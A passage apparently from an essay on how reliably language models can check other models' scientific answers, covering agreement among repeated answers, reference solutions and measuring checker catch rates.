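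These measurements come from law, grading and general test questions, so the correlation in physics could be different. A formula can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, which may be why taking the most common answer helped on the TPBench problems. In the test of medical sensing plans, three answers from the same model were right 80% of the time when they agreed, compared with 46% when they didn't.

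A checker becomes more independent when some of its information comes from outside the models. In the field theory benchmark, for example, Claude Opus 5 had a reference solution and nearly always agreed with the specialists on correctness. Without a reference, a model has to work out the expected answer from its own training. New results usually have no reference, but anyone can collect the producing model's past mistakes and measure how many the checker catches. Planted errors, like the four pulley formulas, may overstate this rate because the producing model did not generate them as plausible answers.
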